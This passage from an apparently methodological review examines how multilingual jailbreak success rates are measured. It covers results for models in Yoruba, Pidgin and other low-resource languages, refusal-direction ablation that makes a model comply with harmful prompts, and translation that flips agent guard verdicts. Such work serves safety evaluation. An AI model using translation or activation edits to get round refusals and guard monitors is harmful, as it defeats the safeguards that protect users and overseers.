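Let N be the number of answers, R the number of refusals, H the number of harmful answers and U the number that show understanding. The main rates are:

- refusal rate = R / N
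- harmful content rate = H / (N − R)
- ASR = H / N
- comprehension rate = U / N

The harmful content rate covers only the answers that are not refusals. Since (N − R) / N equals 1 minus the refusal rate,

ASR = harmful content rate × (1 − refusal rate)

For Gemini 2.0 Flash in English, this gives 0.41 × (1 − 0.69), or 0.13 (the table gives percentages). A low ASR can come from frequent refusals or a low harmful content rate. The harmful content rate can be low because the model answered carefully or because it wrote nonsense, and the comprehension rate should help to distinguish these two cases.

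| Model | Language | Refusal rate | Harmful content rate | ASR | Comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | English | 5 | 63 | 60 | 68 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| | Pidgin | 4 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 41 | 13 | 98 |
| | Yoruba | 55 | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| | Pidgin | 67 | 35 | 12 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47 | 34 | 18 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 41 | 41 | 72 |
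| | Pidgin | 37 | 36 | 23 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 38 | 26 | 16 | 74 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| | Pidgin | 36 | 48 | 31 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 21 | 43 | 34 | 82 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 8 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34 | 20 | 13 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 27 | 39 | 28 | 87 |

GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of safeguards failing in Yoruba. It understood most of the prompts but refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English, and its ASR rose from 18% to 41%. With 120 answers in each language, the 95% intervals for the ASR are about 12–26% in English and 32–50% in Yoruba. Most of the rise is due to the drop in refusals, since the ASR would still have reached about 34% if the harmful content rate among non-refused answers had stayed at its English level of 34%.

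Qwen3 32B's attack success rate (ASR) of 1% in Yoruba is not evidence of safety, because the model understood only 8% of the prompts and refused only 1%. About ten of its 120 answers showed any understanding, and one was harmful. Even if the harmful answer was among those ten, the ASR for understood prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. In Pidgin, where Qwen understood 87% of the prompts, its ASR was 28%, twice as high as in English.

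Aya 101, a model that Cohere trained on 101 languages, looks safer in Yoruba for a similar reason. Its ASR fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, while its comprehension rate fell from 68% to 28%. If it gave harmful answers only to prompts it understood, about 88% of those prompts received a harmful answer in English and 89% in Yoruba. Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55% and had an ASR of 6%, so low comprehension cannot explain its low ASR.

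The attack success rate rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but only two in Yoruba, although Anyanwu and colleagues report that it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. The average across models was 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. Chance could easily explain GPT-4o mini's five-point rise in Pidgin, and Llama 3.1 8B's 12-point rise is borderline. Chance would not easily produce the other four increases in the two languages.

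Pidgin may have had the highest average because models understood enough of it to answer but did not always recognise the harm. Stereotypes had the largest rise, from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. The annotators also counted overly positive generalisations about a group as harmful, so the rates for this category depend on an unusually broad definition of harm.

### When the comprehension rate goes wrong

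According to the table, GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones. It almost certainly does not read Yoruba better than English. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the two English rates add up to 97%, so the annotators probably counted most of its refusals as failures to understand. For Gemini in English, the same two rates add up to 167%, so the annotators must have counted at least 67% of its answers as both refused and understood. They evidently scored the two models' refusals differently.

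The comprehension rates are more believable with refusals left out. GPT-4o mini understood about 94% of the prompts it did not refuse in English, 87% in Pidgin and 73% in Yoruba, assuming that none of its refusals were counted as understood.

A short refusal is poor evidence of whether a model understood the request. The model may answer "I can't help with that" because it understood the full request or because it recognized one alarming word. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting comprehension only for answers that are not refusals and testing it separately for requests the model refuses.

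In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers (11%, or about 13) than answers that showed it had understood the prompt (8%, or about 10), so at least three harmful answers came from prompts it had not understood. This may be because the model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and the rules for hate speech counted the use of a slur as harmful. Repeating a prompt that contained a slur would therefore count as a harmful answer, even though it gave the user nothing they had not already written.

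This also weakens the result for Llama 3.3 70B, whose ASR rose from 16% in English to 31% in Yoruba. Only 20% of its Yoruba answers counted as helpful, so more than a third of the harmful answers did not engage with the request. GPT-4o mini's increase does not have this problem, because 57% of its Yoruba answers were helpful.

High agreement between annotators does not rule out such errors. In English, 69% of Gemini's answers were marked as refusals and 48% as helpful, although under the guidelines a refusal is never helpful. At least 17% of the answers must have received both labels, yet kappa for helpfulness was 0.98, so the annotators departed from the guidelines in almost exactly the same way.

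### Separating refusals from failed answers

Zhang and colleagues found far fewer failures to understand in xAI's Grok models, which gave harmful answers more often in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. To check whether incomprehension explained the difference, they had GPT-4.1 mini sort 50,400 answers per language into genuine responses and failures to understand. The failure rate was 4.0% in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali, or 2.2% overall. Excluding these answers changed each language's attack success rate (ASR) by less than one percentage point, and English still had the highest ASR, at 22.3%, compared with 12.5–16.1% for the others.

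Differences between models probably explain much of the contrast with the Yoruba results. The Grok models are large commercial systems, whereas the two models that understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts are open-weight models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Gemini, also a commercial model, understood 92% of the same prompts. Language also matters, since the Grok failure rate was about six times as high in Javanese as in Bengali. A low failure rate for Grok in Swahili is therefore poor evidence of how well Llama, or even Grok, understands Yoruba.

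The two studies also set different standards. In one, GPT-4.1 mini had to count an answer as genuine if it refused the request in any language or engaged with the content at all. An answer would therefore count even if the model had recognised only one word and refused, or had discussed the right topic but misunderstood the request. Anyanwu and colleagues asked their annotators to look for "genuine understanding", so the same answers could have had a lower comprehension rate under their rules.

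Researchers can also test comprehension separately from safety. Nawal and colleagues asked each model to summarise in English the goal of a harmful request. Four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters succeeded with 99% of the English requests, but with only 10–48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. Two larger open-weight models and four commercial ones succeeded with 60–95% of the requests in these four languages.

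Nawal and colleagues then had a model sort the answers that the first judge had not labelled harmful. The table gives the percentages that were refusals and failures (vague, confused or unreadable answers). The sorting model labelled the remaining few per cent at least partly harmful.

| Language of the request | Small models, refusals | Small models, failures | Commercial models, refusals | Commercial models, failures |
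|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 23.8 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Igbo | 27.3 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 27.8 |
| Swahili | 43.6 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 12.0 |
| Lao | 23.3 | 71.2 | 88.2 | 8.2 |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1 | 54.2 | 85.5 | 10.0 |

A "safe" label in Igbo therefore usually meant a refusal for the commercial models and a failed answer for the small ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because no person checked this sorting, and some of the vague answers may have been deliberate evasions of harmful requests. The difference between the small and commercial models is still large.

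The small models also gave harmful answers to requests they did not understand. Each request included a web address, and the model could fetch an English page that directly supported the harmful task. With copyright requests left out, the harm rate for requests the small models understood was about the same in English (68%) and the low-resource languages (71%). For requests they did not understand, it fell from 64% in English to 54% in the low-resource languages. The models could presumably take harmful details from the English page without knowing what the user had asked.

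If testers deal with these problems by keeping only the prompts that a model understood, they probably favour short, plain prompts, as a filter for translation quality does, so the results are no longer comparable with those for the full English set. Zhou and colleagues used a better method. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to state what each mixed-language prompt was requesting, then repeated their comparison using only requests that the model had understood in both versions, as a check on the main analysis. This comparison still leaves out the prompts that are hardest to understand, and the model's behaviour on those remains unknown.

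### Looking for refusal inside the model

Oppong and colleagues examined models' activations, partly because they considered model judges unreliable in the languages they studied. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question to make a literal version, and also produced a localised version.

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each with its own activations. For one layer, let d_en be the average for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones (the English refusal direction), and let d_L be the same difference in an African language. Then

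retained share = 100 × (d_en · d_L) / (d_en · d_en)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If each list had only two numbers, say d_en = (10, 0) and d_L = (1, 6), the retained share would be 100 × 10 / 100, or 10%. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is still fairly large in the second language, but mostly in another direction. A low share can therefore mean that the model barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or that it separates them in a different way.

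The table gives the retained share at layer 16 as a percentage, first for literal prompts and then for localised ones. A negative value means that the harmful prompts moved away from the English direction.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7, 2.4 | 5.8, 4.9 | 8.6, 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6, −2.9 | −1.6, −3.7 | 1.0, −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1, 1.9 | −7.4, −7.6 | −1.2, 0.5 |
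| Swahili | −7.4, −7.7 | 27.3, 27.7 | −1.1, −2.3 |

Localising the prompts changed the share by at most about three points. The low values therefore seem to be due more to the language than to unfamiliar local content. The models may also have had trouble reading the text, especially in Amharic, where words break into many tokens.

The retained share is a poor guide to what a model will write. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that the models would produce a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. For literal prompts, this probability averaged 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English direction and Swahili had the highest share of all in Llama. The estimate misses refusals that use other wording or an unexpected language.

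Mistral had a low retained share in both Swahili and Amharic, but its answers in the two languages differed. Native speakers found that it gave a fluent and harmful answer to one Swahili prompt, but its Amharic output was often unstable. The activations do not distinguish a model that understood and complied from one that produced broken text.

Ivanova also changed the model's activations. Earlier work had suggested that one refusal direction operates in nearly all languages, but it included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. Ivanova tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B, removing the English refusal direction in one experiment and adding it in another. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, as judged by a guard model.

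| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

The English direction affected refusals in all three languages, but adding it worked much better in Belarusian. Transfer to English was weaker. Removing the Belarusian direction made the model answer 93% of the harmful English prompts, up from the usual 5%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised this only to 6%. Ivanova concludes that languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably share a refusal direction, and that the other languages do not provide a usable one.

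The Bashkir results also help interpret the LoDNA figures. At layer 30, which Ivanova used in the main test, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, which would give a retained share close to zero. Yet adding the English direction cut non-refusals by more than half. A low share is therefore consistent with a model that can refuse in a language but does not do so when it reads a harmful prompt. The share may also depend on which layer is measured, since the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40.

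Like the success rates in *Minionese*, Ivanova's percentages may include useless answers that were not refusals. In Belarusian, the unchanged model failed to refuse about 24% of the harmful prompts but gave harmful answers to only 16%. The difference could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik if the model writes those languages badly.

Native speakers could check whether adding the English direction restored a safeguard by comparing the model's Hausa answers before and after the change. The safeguard would be restored if harmful answers became clear refusals and the model still answered harmless questions properly. If the answers became gibberish instead, the attack success rate would fall just as far, but the model would be no better at recognising harm.

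## Comparing attack success between languages

If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 20% in Igbo, the difference may reflect the language, but it could also come from different prompts, extra tries, a less accurate judge or chance.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates (ASRs) to survival rates in medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive and 40% on the old one do, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the new treatment is better is also a claim about other patients, and the trial would not support that claim if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three. An ASR likewise estimates a wider probability. Two ASRs can be compared if they meet the conditions of conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

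Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, so the definition of success, the harmful goals and the number of tries should be the same in both languages. The 79% rate from Yong and colleagues counts a success in any of four languages, so it is not comparable to a rate from one try in English.

Measurement validity means that each ASR measures the probability it stands for. Including harmless prompts can undermine this. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Such prompts can create a gap in ASR between languages, because a model that refuses harmless questions more often in Thai than in English will look safer in Thai.

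A judge can also distort the comparison, even when it is equally accurate on both sides. In one example from the paper, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of safe ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The same can happen between two languages, as in the earlier example with English and Igbo.

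Using translations of the same prompts in every language deals with part of the problem. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B this way in English and 11 other languages. It used a paired bootstrap to check whether a gap could be due to chance. This method recalculates the gap many times, each time on prompts drawn at random with repeats allowed, and keeps each prompt's English and translated results together. One of the models refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in all the languages, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere. The other model's weakness outside English was in safety, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

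### The 79-language study

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure is the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts a model answered safely in English but unsafely in another language, out of all those it answered safely in English. The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The study seems to be the academic version of research by Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data for AI and is a division of the translation company Welocalize. Welo Data's press release (2025) describes a study of ten models in 79 languages, and its white paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has the same main title as the academic study. Migone's name is also in the file name of a later release (Welo Data, 2026). Evidence that models need better multilingual training helps the company sell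 its data, which doesn't make the results wrong but does make an independent replication more valuable.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports smaller gaps for Austronesian and Indo-European languages, no effect of word order, and a pattern that seems to follow how much data each family has. But Migone found that the shared ordering of the families was confounded with broken translations, so a family could have a high bypass rate because its prompts were badly translated. Models also differed in which families were weakest. Those differences remained under all the study's controls, and they are harder to attribute to translation if every model received the same prompts.

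Migone calculated bypass rates for ten models using three ways of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the models changed rank depending on the method, although all three calculations used the same answers.

A bypass rate counts only the prompts a model answered safely in English, so it can make a model look safer than one that fails less often on the same prompts. Suppose Model A answers 90 of 100 prompts safely in English and gives unsafe answers to 27 of those 90 in Hausa, for a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely in English and fails on 15 of them in Hausa, for a rate of 25%. Model B's rate is lower, but it leaves out the 30 hardest prompts that Model A's rate includes, because Model B had already failed on them in English. If 18 of Model A's 27 Hausa failures were on those 30 prompts, then on the 60 prompts both models answered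 safely in English, Model A's rate is 15% (9 of 60) and Model B's is still 25%.

### How chance can look like a bypass

Comparing only the prompts that a model answered safely in English is meant to remove failures unrelated to translation. It removes only some of them, because a model that answered a prompt safely once may answer it unsafely the next time.

Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer each time it is sent, whatever the language. Of 1,000 prompts sent in English, about 800 get a safe answer. If the testers then send those 800 in Hausa, about 160 get an unsafe answer. The bypass rate is 20%, although the language makes no difference. Sending the 800 prompts in English again would give the same result.

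Real prompts differ, and this makes the false bypass rate smaller. If m is the average chance of an unsafe answer and v is the variance of that chance between prompts, then without any effect of language

bypass rate = m − v / (1 − m)

If half the prompts never get an unsafe answer and the other half get one 40% of the time, the average is still 20%, the variance is 0.04, and the false bypass rate is 15%. The false bypass rate falls to zero if each prompt either always or never gets an unsafe answer, and it can never exceed m, the model's ordinary unsafe rate.

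That ceiling helps in judging the 79-language results. According to Welo Data, unsafe answers to prompts about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. Chance could account for a bypass rate of at most 10% on those prompts. But if a model already gives unsafe answers to a fifth of the English prompts, chance could account for most of a 22% bypass rate. Each model's English rate would show which case applies.

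### Repeats, rewordings and placebos

Testers can run the English prompts twice to measure how much of the bypass rate comes from random variation between runs. If 900 prompts get a safe answer in the first English run, and 90 of these get an unsafe answer in the second run and 270 get one in Hausa, the bypass rates are 10% and 30%. Translation could account for the remaining 20 percentage points.

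Repeating a prompt measures randomness in the model's answers, but translation also changes the wording. A model set to give its most likely answer may respond the same way each time a prompt is repeated, but differently if one word is replaced with a synonym. Testers therefore need English paraphrases as well. If paraphrased English prompts had a bypass rate of 25% in the same example, only five percentage points would be left to attribute to the other language and any translation errors.

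Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), of the company Kontext, used all of these controls in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested guard models that watch an AI agent and decide, before each use of a tool, whether to block it. Their benchmark has 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from tasks such as banking and travel. The steps come from 58 user requests, which they translated into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left the agent's notes, its earlier actions and the action to be judged unchanged, so a changed verdict could not come from a changed action.

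They also made a placebo, a version of the English request with only the spacing altered, and six English rewordings. A verdict "flips" if it differs from the verdict on the original English. The main measure is

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate in the language − flip rate with the placebo

The table gives the unadjusted flip rates in per cent for six of the 19 guards. A dash means the researchers did not test the guard in that language. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not in the table because it changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts in any condition.

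| Guard | Placebo | English, reworded by a person | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | – | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |

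Subtracting the placebo rate can remove most of the apparent effect of language. GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 6.1% when only the spacing changed (the placebo), so its adjusted rate is 0.4 points. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 11.1% of its verdicts in Amharic and 3.8% under the placebo, so its adjusted rate is 7.3 points.

Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted rate rose from 1.5 points in French and 2.1 in German to 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The rates for Claude and Gemini changed by at most about one point, but the researchers did not test Claude in the two low-resource languages.

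Rewording explains part of the effect for some guards. ShieldAgent's adjusted rate in Swahili is 10.5 points, but a human-written English rewording alone flipped 7.1% of its verdicts. Measured against that rewording, the Swahili effect is about five points. On average, translation still changed ShieldAgent's verdicts about twice as much as paraphrasing did (7.7 points compared with 3.5), and every guard whose verdicts changed at all was affected more by translation.

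A flip rate counts verdicts that changed in either direction, so it does not show whether a guard got worse. ShieldAgent flipped many verdicts in Swahili, but it mistakenly blocked fewer safe steps and caught nearly as many attacks as in English. Nemotron Nano 9B flipped only 3.9% of its verdicts in Amharic, yet the share of attacks it caught fell by 7.4 points, from 54% in English. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, the share of safe steps it blocked instead rose by 5.0 points in Amharic.

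Subtracting the placebo rate also slightly understates the effect of language for an erratic guard, because a verdict flipped by both noise and language returns to its original value. If noise flips 12.7% of verdicts, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B with the placebo, and language independently flips 10%, the observed rate is 20.2% and the adjusted rate is 7.5 points instead of 10.

When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It evidently judged each action from the agent's record alone, so its stability is no evidence that it understands Amharic.

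Several other guards seem to have reacted to the mix of languages in the record. Their extra flips were more common where the request had been translated but the agent's notes still repeated it in English. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from mixing languages, and testing a version with the whole record in Amharic would help separate that from the effect of Amharic itself.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because all the steps come from 58 requests, a few of which greatly affected the results. Translating one request about Paris hotels into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two models and a back-translation to check those translations.

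### Splitting a failure into its parts

Controls show how much of a gap remains after noise and rewording. Zhang and colleagues tried to go further and divide the rest among the model, the prompt and the language. They borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "students" are language models and a "correct answer" is a safe one. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

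P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ_j, the model's general safety
- δ_jL, how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than its general level suggests
- β_i, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ_L, how much harder the language makes prompts in general
- τ_iL, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
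- α_i, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Zhang and colleagues call τ the "cross-lingual safety gap", but it is a property of a single prompt, not a difference between two attack success rates.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has θ = 2.0, and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 1. In Swahili, γ = 0.2, δ = −0.3 and τ = 1.5.

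| Terms included | Value inside σ | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 18% |
| Swahili, with language difficulty (γ) | 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3 | 21% |
| Also the model's weakness in Swahili (δ) | 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 | 27% |
| Also the prompt's extra difficulty (τ) | 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5 | 62% |

The gap for this prompt is 44 points, most of it from τ. For a much safer model, with θ = 6.0 and everything else unchanged, the chance of an unsafe answer to the same prompt rises from 0.4% in English to 2.9% in Swahili, a gap of 2.5 points. The language has the same effect on both models, but the gap in ASR is almost 18 times as large for the weaker one. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is safe enough to give few unsafe answers despite the effect, at least on prompts this easy.

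The equation alone does not determine γ and τ separately. If every Swahili prompt became one unit harder, the statistical model would fit equally well with γ one unit higher or with every τ one unit higher. Examiners solve this problem with anchor questions, which should be equally hard for both groups of students. Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts that were answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, measured how much the results for each remaining prompt differed between English and the other languages, and chose the 40 prompts with the smallest differences as anchors. The statistical model holds τ close to zero for these anchors. For the other prompts, it pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

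Choosing anchors this way is somewhat circular, because it measures differences before the scale is fixed. In simulations, the method worked well when translation was as likely to make prompts easier as harder. When translation made half the prompts harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had changed, which is worse than picking at random. There is a similar ambiguity between γ and δ, whichever anchors are used. If all the models were one unit less safe in Swahili, this could appear in the equation as a harder language or as weaker models, depending only on the assumptions built into the fit.

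Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to test 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as safe if it was a refusal or gave only high-level information of no practical use.

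Large positive values of τ were most common in the languages with the least text. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were still harder than in English. The share was 17–27% in the other seven languages. The highest values were concentrated in prompts about theft, weapons and other physical harms.

Some of these prompts may have lost their threatening sense even when translated well. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to US social security numbers, in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. In five of the 12, the request also sounded different, for example less threatening or more formal. There was no comparison group of ordinary prompts, so it is unclear whether such mismatches are more common among prompts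 with extreme values.

This method's lists of problem prompts need careful interpretation because they depend partly on the reference language. When the researchers used other languages instead of English as the reference, the lists of the 100 highest values overlapped by 0.38 on average (shared entries divided by all entries on either list), so two lists typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would give, but nearly half of each list still differed.

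The method predicts missing results well. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data, the fitted model scored a safe answer above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. When they hid an entire language, the figure was 87.5%, while averages of the other results for each prompt and language did no better than chance. τ didn't help there because a prompt's special difficulty in a language can't be estimated without data from that language, so the predictions relied on which models were safe and which prompts were hard.

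### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest ASR in English. These were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 overstates the number of independent cases, because configurations of the same model behave alike. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If English were no different from the other nine languages, it would be the least safe for 1.6 of the 16 on average.

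The size of the reversal varied even more. It was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In the configurations that did not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's average unsafe rate across all ten languages was only about 3%, or about nine prompts in 315, so a difference of a few prompts could change which language came last.

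Zhang and colleagues checked several explanations for the reversal. Failures to understand changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point, as described earlier. Using English as the reference did not explain the reversal either, since the count stayed between 19 and 22 with each of the nine alternatives. They then read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the reversed configurations and confirmed the pattern of detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

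The repeat on XSafety supports the general finding, as English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal, and eight from OpenAI now did. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts and languages tested. Only four of the ten languages were the same in both datasets, and the repeat used one answer per prompt instead of ten.

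Translation could still contribute to the differences between languages. English speakers wrote MultiJail's prompts, and a translation that makes a request milder or muddled will often make it safer to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that unfamiliar wording should make the other languages less safe, but that does not rule out translations that removed the harm from a request. Their better argument is that all the models received the same translations and only some were safer outside English, so translation alone cannot explain the difference between companies. They cannot say what does, though they suggest that the companies may have trained for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

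These results seem to contradict Welo Data's *Evals*, a leaderboard based on 50 prompts, which states that every model it tested became less safe outside English. The two projects used different prompts, languages and probably models, so both could be right. A bypass rate like Migone's could not have shown that a model was safer outside English, because it counts only prompts that got a safe response in English and an unsafe one in another language.

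Suppose that 1,000 prompts got unsafe answers at Grok's average rates: 80 in both languages, 140 only in English, 43 only in Bengali and 737 in neither. Of the 780 prompts answered safely in English, 43 got an unsafe answer in Bengali. This bypass rate of 5.5% from English to Bengali sounds like a weakness in Bengali. In the opposite direction, the rate is 140 out of the 877 answered safely in Bengali, or 16%. Reporting all four counts shows that the model is safer in Bengali.

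### Why published gaps disagree

Four studies tested the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Yoruba and reported rates from 9% to 100%.

| Study | Prompts | What the rate counts | Yoruba rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | 385 translated from English | Answers not labelled as refusals | 100% |
| *Refusal Direction is Universal* | 572 translated from English | Compliance, judged by a guard model after translation into English | 82.9% |
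| Anyanwu and colleagues | About 120 answers to prompts adapted to or written about Nigeria | Harmful answers, judged by native speakers | 11% |
| Gaikwad | 75 translated from English | Unsafe answers, judged by a small guard model | 9.3% |

Part of the difference between the rates comes from what each study counts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) interprets its 82.9% as a critical absence of refusal in Yoruba, and the native speakers in the third study also found no refusals. But they judged that the model had understood only 8% of the prompts, so most of its responses were of little use to anyone. Studies will report rates near 100% if they count missing refusals and near 10% if they count harmful content. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating missing refusals as evidence of harmful content.

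Both studies found low attack success rates in Yoruba, but the gap with English runs in opposite directions because their English results differ. Gaikwad found no unsafe answers in English, so the Yoruba rate was 9 points higher. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reported an English rate of 34%, so its Yoruba rate was 23 points lower. The different seed prompts are a likely reason. Gaikwad used plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, which Llama had learned to refuse in English, while the other study included political falsehoods and stereotypes and defined harm broadly.

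The gap between languages can also reverse from one model to another, even with the same prompts and judge. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, switching from English to other languages raised Olmo's ASR and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's. Averages over several models hide such differences and can lead readers to miscalculate the gap. Shukla and colleagues report an ASR above 45% for Llama 3 8B in Gujarati and Kannada, but their English average of 4.7% apparently covers all three of their models, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give the gap for any one model.

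The number of answers collected per prompt affects attack success rate (ASR) more in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where more prompts got a mix of safe and unsafe answers. Suppose a model always fails on 10% of its English prompts and never on the rest, but has a 10% chance of failing on every Javanese prompt. With one try per prompt, both languages have an ASR of 10%. With ten tries, if one unsafe answer is enough to count as a success, English stays at 10% and Javanese reaches 65%. The number of turns can also matter, and Marx and Dunaiski got very different rates from single prompts and from conversations.

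Gaps can also look small because of how a study calculates them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores in English with their scores across four languages, and reports an average drop of 0.03 for the 12 models without perfect scores. The sample sizes, 670 prompts in English and 2,680 in total, imply that English is one of the four. The drop from English to the other three languages is therefore a third larger than the published figure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the biggest change, it is 0.16 instead of 0.12. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher across the four languages than in English, in line with the reversal in MultiJail.

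The two models with perfect scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a gap of zero. As with the very safe model in the worked example, the prompts may be too easy to reveal a difference. Harder prompts, on which the models sometimes fail in English, would better test whether language still affects them.

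## What a test result says about real jailbreak risk

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts whose answers were labeled as successful attacks. Whether those answers lead to harm depends on factors the test did not measure, which differ between an attacker who translates prompts into the language and an ordinary speaker of it. An ASR of 20% in Hausa could mean almost no added capability for the attacker and still matter a great deal to people who speak Hausa.

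### What a translating attacker gains

A judge can label an answer harmful even if it is of little use to anyone. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a user who asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model replied that the hair would need its root and suggested consulting a lawyer. The human judge found this unacceptable because the tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea. That label is defensible, but the answer gave the user very little information.

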